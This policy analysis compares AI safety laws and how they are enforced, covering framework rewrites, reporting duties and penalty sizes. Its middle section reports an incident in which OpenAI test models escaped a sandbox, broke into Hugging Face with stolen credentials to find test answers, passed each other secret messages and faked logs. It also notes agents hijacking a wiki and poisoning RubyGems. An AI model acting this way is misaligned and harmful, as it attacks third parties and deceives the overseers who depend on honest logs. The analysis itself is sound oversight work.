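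The employee is partly right about the wording. The earlier exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it would pause while others pressed ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It therefore removed the promise through its general power to amend the policy, not through the exception, and did so before the promise had been tested. That is more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break, but it also meant that the exception's conditions, including the public campaign for regulation, never applied. Some of them survive in a weaker form, since a Risk Report that relies on competitors' conduct must describe what Anthropic did to encourage appropriate regulation.

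### What a rewrite does to a legal duty

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer that rewrites its framework also changes what the law requires of it. The change needs neither a legislative vote nor an official's approval.

New York and Illinois have essentially the same rule as SB 53, which gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. The framework must still cover the topics listed in the statute, such as danger thresholds and mitigations, so a developer can't delete the chapter on weapons, but it can raise the threshold in that chapter. The law sets no standard for a good justification, so a developer could presumably cite a competitor's release of a similar model.

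A company's best-known safety framework is not necessarily the one that sets its legal duties. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". It published one for California in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore did not automatically change Anthropic's obligations under California law. For the same reason, the policy's earlier promise to pause may never have been enforceable there.

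California's attorney general could challenge that separation. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition whatever the company calls it. Anthropic would probably reply that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense, to mean existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. But any event on that scale would also meet the statute's much lower threshold. If the attorney general lost, a company could keep its ambitious promises in a separate document from its legal duties, and break those promises without breaching the duty to follow its framework.

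If a developer's legal framework contains an exception for competitors like OpenAI's, the developer can lower its safeguards after a rival's release without changing the framework. It would still have complied with the framework, and the rule on material changes would not apply. The public would learn of the lower safeguards only if the developer announced them, as the framework promises, or later from the report on a new model. A developer that expects to relax its rules therefore has a reason to write the exception in advance.

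Requiring companies to publish changes to their frameworks before they take effect would make it harder to rewrite a framework to release a particular model. Anthropic has already promised this for its voluntary policy, where the board must approve each change and the company must publish the new version by its effective date. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office an updated framework within five business days. But a long waiting period would also delay improvements, such as Anthropic's July 2026 rule that it must disclose when it has redacted a public Risk Report.

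Legislators could apply the waiting period only to changes that weaken a framework, but someone would have to decide which ones do. The July revision that added the redaction rule also reduced guaranteed access to the fully unredacted reports from all regular staff to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely. Restricting access could be good security, but it also leaves fewer employees able to object.

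## What the enacted rules have done in practice

Large developers have had to follow their own safety frameworks under California's SB 53 since January 1, 2026, and the EU's AI Office has been able to fine model providers since August 2. There is no public record of a fine under either law. The New York and Illinois acts do not take effect until January 1, 2027. The evidence so far consists of a few accusations, some official questions, at least two incident reports and one serious incident that several of the deleted provisions would probably have covered.

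### California's first eleven months

In February, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework called for special protections against deception and sabotage once a model posed a high cybersecurity risk, as this model did.

The group's September accusation is easier for outsiders to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. (The EU's Code of Practice requires assessment of the same four risks.) Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such ratings in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview,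 GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

OpenAI may have rated the models without publishing the results. Any breach would then be a failure to publish a summary of the assessment. An auditor with access to the company's files could quickly find out, but the legislature removed the audit requirement from SB 53. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million.

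Outsiders know almost nothing about what developers have sent the state. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) instead writes an anonymised annual summary for the governor and legislature, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. The law's first year has not yet ended. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

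Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). He was then investigating sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, a matter the law does not cover. He has since announced an investigation into OpenAI's summer incident but has not made any findings public.

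### The EU's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative.

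Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company has to answer a formal request. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a second one and can fine the company for ignoring that.

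In October Virkkunen spoke again about requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that named both companies as recipients and linked the requests to hacks by both companies' models. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or new ones. The AI Office had first looked at documents the companies volunteered and found them insufficient. No state law gives an official a comparable routine power to demand more detail, although attorneys general have general powers to investigate.

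The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, as the Code's chairs urged in 2025. Its reach is still incomplete, because providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as Tech Policy Press notes.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In early summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its researchers switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages.

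The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might be storing the answers to their test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials, among other methods. The evaluation group METR later found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

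Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9 while the incident was under way, and a more capable unreleased model.

### Who would have had to be told

OpenAI knew of its models' role by July 21, so each deadline in the table runs from that day. The true deadlines could have been earlier.

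| Text | In force in July 2026? | Reportable? | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | No, never enacted | Probably | Attorney general | 15 days: August 5 |
| SB 53 as signed | Yes | Arguable, but the state says no | Cal OES | 15 days: August 5 |
| RAISE Act as passed | No, replaced in March 2026 | Probably | State homeland security division | 72 hours: July 24 |
| RAISE Act as amended | No, starts January 2027 | Arguable | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours: July 24 |
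| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories such as OpenAI | Probably | AI Office | 5 days: July 26 |

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 as signed require death, injury, or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) splits this fourth kind into three conditions and finds each uncertain.

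The first condition is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they did. METR later described faked logs, which make this condition much easier to meet.

The second is that the deception happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests when it reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. The test was meant to bring out hacking skill within a controlled environment, and nothing suggests that OpenAI designed it to see whether the agents would falsify records or attack a real company.

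The third condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, since the financial damage was limited. There is a reasonable counterargument, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the attack would have to point to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and an attack to obtain test answers falls far short of either threshold.

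Cal OES decided that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but this incident was unusual because a model left its test environment and attacked another company by itself.

**The July 2025 draft of SB 53** did not have the third condition, and it also counted a loss of control that damaged only property. It covered large developers' foundation models of any size, another advantage that became relevant only this summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the September amendments excluded models below the compute threshold. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that no public data confirm whether OpenAI's internal model used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If it used less, the signed law does not require a report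 about that model.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed required a report when a critical failure of safety controls gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. A sandbox from which hundreds of agents escape has plausibly failed in that way, and the bill's definition of critical harm included a model committing a serious crime with little human involvement. Under this text, OpenAI would not have needed to decide whether its models had been deceptive or whether the increase in risk was material. The amended act copies California's definition, so the same three doubts apply to it, as they do to Illinois's SB 315.

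*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) examines whether the Act required a report in the Hugging Face case. Article 55 requires reports of "serious incidents", but the Act defines that term for AI systems, not for models. The only part of the definition that could fit the case is "serious harm to property", which lawyers usually take to mean physical property. On the narrowest reading, no report was due.

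The Commission's guidelines and the Code fill this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch consider the wording broad enough to include a breach in which the model is the attacker. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission has said it will enforce the Act on this basis.

It is also unclear whether the reporting rules cover models that are not on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. MLex (2026) adds that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and that nobody is sure how to treat a contained test that escapes into the real world. GPT-5.6 Sol's release strengthens the argument for reporting. Bastians and Herbosch contend that once a marketed model brings an incident within the Act, the report must also cover any other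 model that played a significant part. It is much less certain that the rules would apply to an incident involving only internal models, which may well be a company's most capable models.

OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the intrusion. But 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true, since the date of OpenAI's notice is not public and it may have arrived after the post. Benifei also wanted the Office to use its powers more actively, but in July it had no powers over model providers that it could use. It sent its first requests within two weeks of the Yicai article.

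OpenAI's other incidents suggest that what gets reported depends heavily on how the company interprets the duty. OpenAI filed a report on a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over as a message channel, but the Commission declined to say when the report was filed (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal.

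Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill had a 72-hour reporting rule, and its first annual audits were due in 2026. However, its ban on using dangerous models exempted reasonable evaluation, so it might not have stopped the test. An auditor might have noticed beforehand that the sandbox was weak, though this is speculation.

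### The price of one breach

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue releases a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, without ever writing the safety framework it needs. It knows it is breaking the law. The model poses a material risk to life, but nobody has been hurt. (SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered only models costing more than $100 million, so assume the bill was a dollar higher.)

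| Text | First violation | Later violation | How the maximum arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | $10 million | $30 million | 10% and 30% of $100 million, only if the danger is imminent or harm has occurred |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | $1 million | $10 million | Fixed sums for knowing and dangerous violations |
| SB 53 as signed | $1 million | $1 million | Fixed maximum, scaled to severity |
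| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million | $30 million | Fixed maximums |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $3 million | Fixed maximums |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | Fixed maximums |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | $300 million | 3% of $10 billion, which is more than the alternative of €15 million |

Cooley gives the figures for both versions of RAISE, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives those for Illinois. The EU fine would be for failing to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55, because the EU AI Act itself does not mention safety frameworks.

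This company's revenue is about $1.1 million an hour, so California's maximum penalty is less than an hour's revenue, while the EU's is eleven days' revenue. The EU penalty would come only at the end of a long procedure, though, and the Commission would probably ask questions and order changes first.

The ranking depends on the facts chosen. If the danger was real but not imminent, SB 1047 would have allowed no fine. For an unknowing breach that endangered nobody, the signed SB 53 allows a much larger fine than its July draft did. The ranking also depends on the model's cost. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act give the same result here only because 10% of $100 million equals RAISE's fixed maximum. For a model costing $1 billion, SB 1047's first fine could have reached $100 million, while RAISE's maximum would have stayed at $10 million.

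### Can others act on what developers disclose?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the best case for SB 53's approach. It argues that regulating early may entrench bad policy, while regulating late may leave people unprotected. A law that makes companies disclose evidence and lets public bodies check it gives legislators better evidence to act on. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also co-led the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53, so the report is partly a defence of his own design. It nonetheless concedes that California needs better outside assessment and more information about serious incidents.

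The Midas Project's accusations are the best evidence for this view. Before 2026, an outsider who caught OpenAI ignoring its own framework could do little more than embarrass the company, but now they can allege that it broke the law. Someone still has to act on the allegation, and Bonta has announced no action over either accusation.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted this difficulty. It argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two accusations against OpenAI fit that prediction well.

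The Hugging Face case is worse for the disclosure argument, because SB 53 did not produce the disclosures that mattered. The victim announced the attack, and OpenAI then explained it voluntarily. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI limited them to events from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had responded.

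Officials did act once they knew. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama has no frontier AI law, so it must be relying on other powers. These responses support the idea that others can act when they have information, and suggest that SB 53's definitions are too narrow to provide it.

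Even if a report had been compulsory, it would have given California little information. According to LawAI, a developer only has to give the date of the incident, describe it briefly, explain why it meets the definition and state whether the model was in internal use. OpenAI's public account contained more than that. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use might be more useful, but each company decides how thoroughly to assess those risks, and the law does not authorise Cal OES to pass the summaries on.

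Newsom's office defends SB 53 as a law designed to be updated, and a California executive order now directs state agencies to recommend a new definition that would cover incidents like this one. LawAI proposes requiring reports of stolen weights and of models that get around their developer's controls, even if no one is hurt. It would apply this duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models. Much of this proposal was in the July 2025 draft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.
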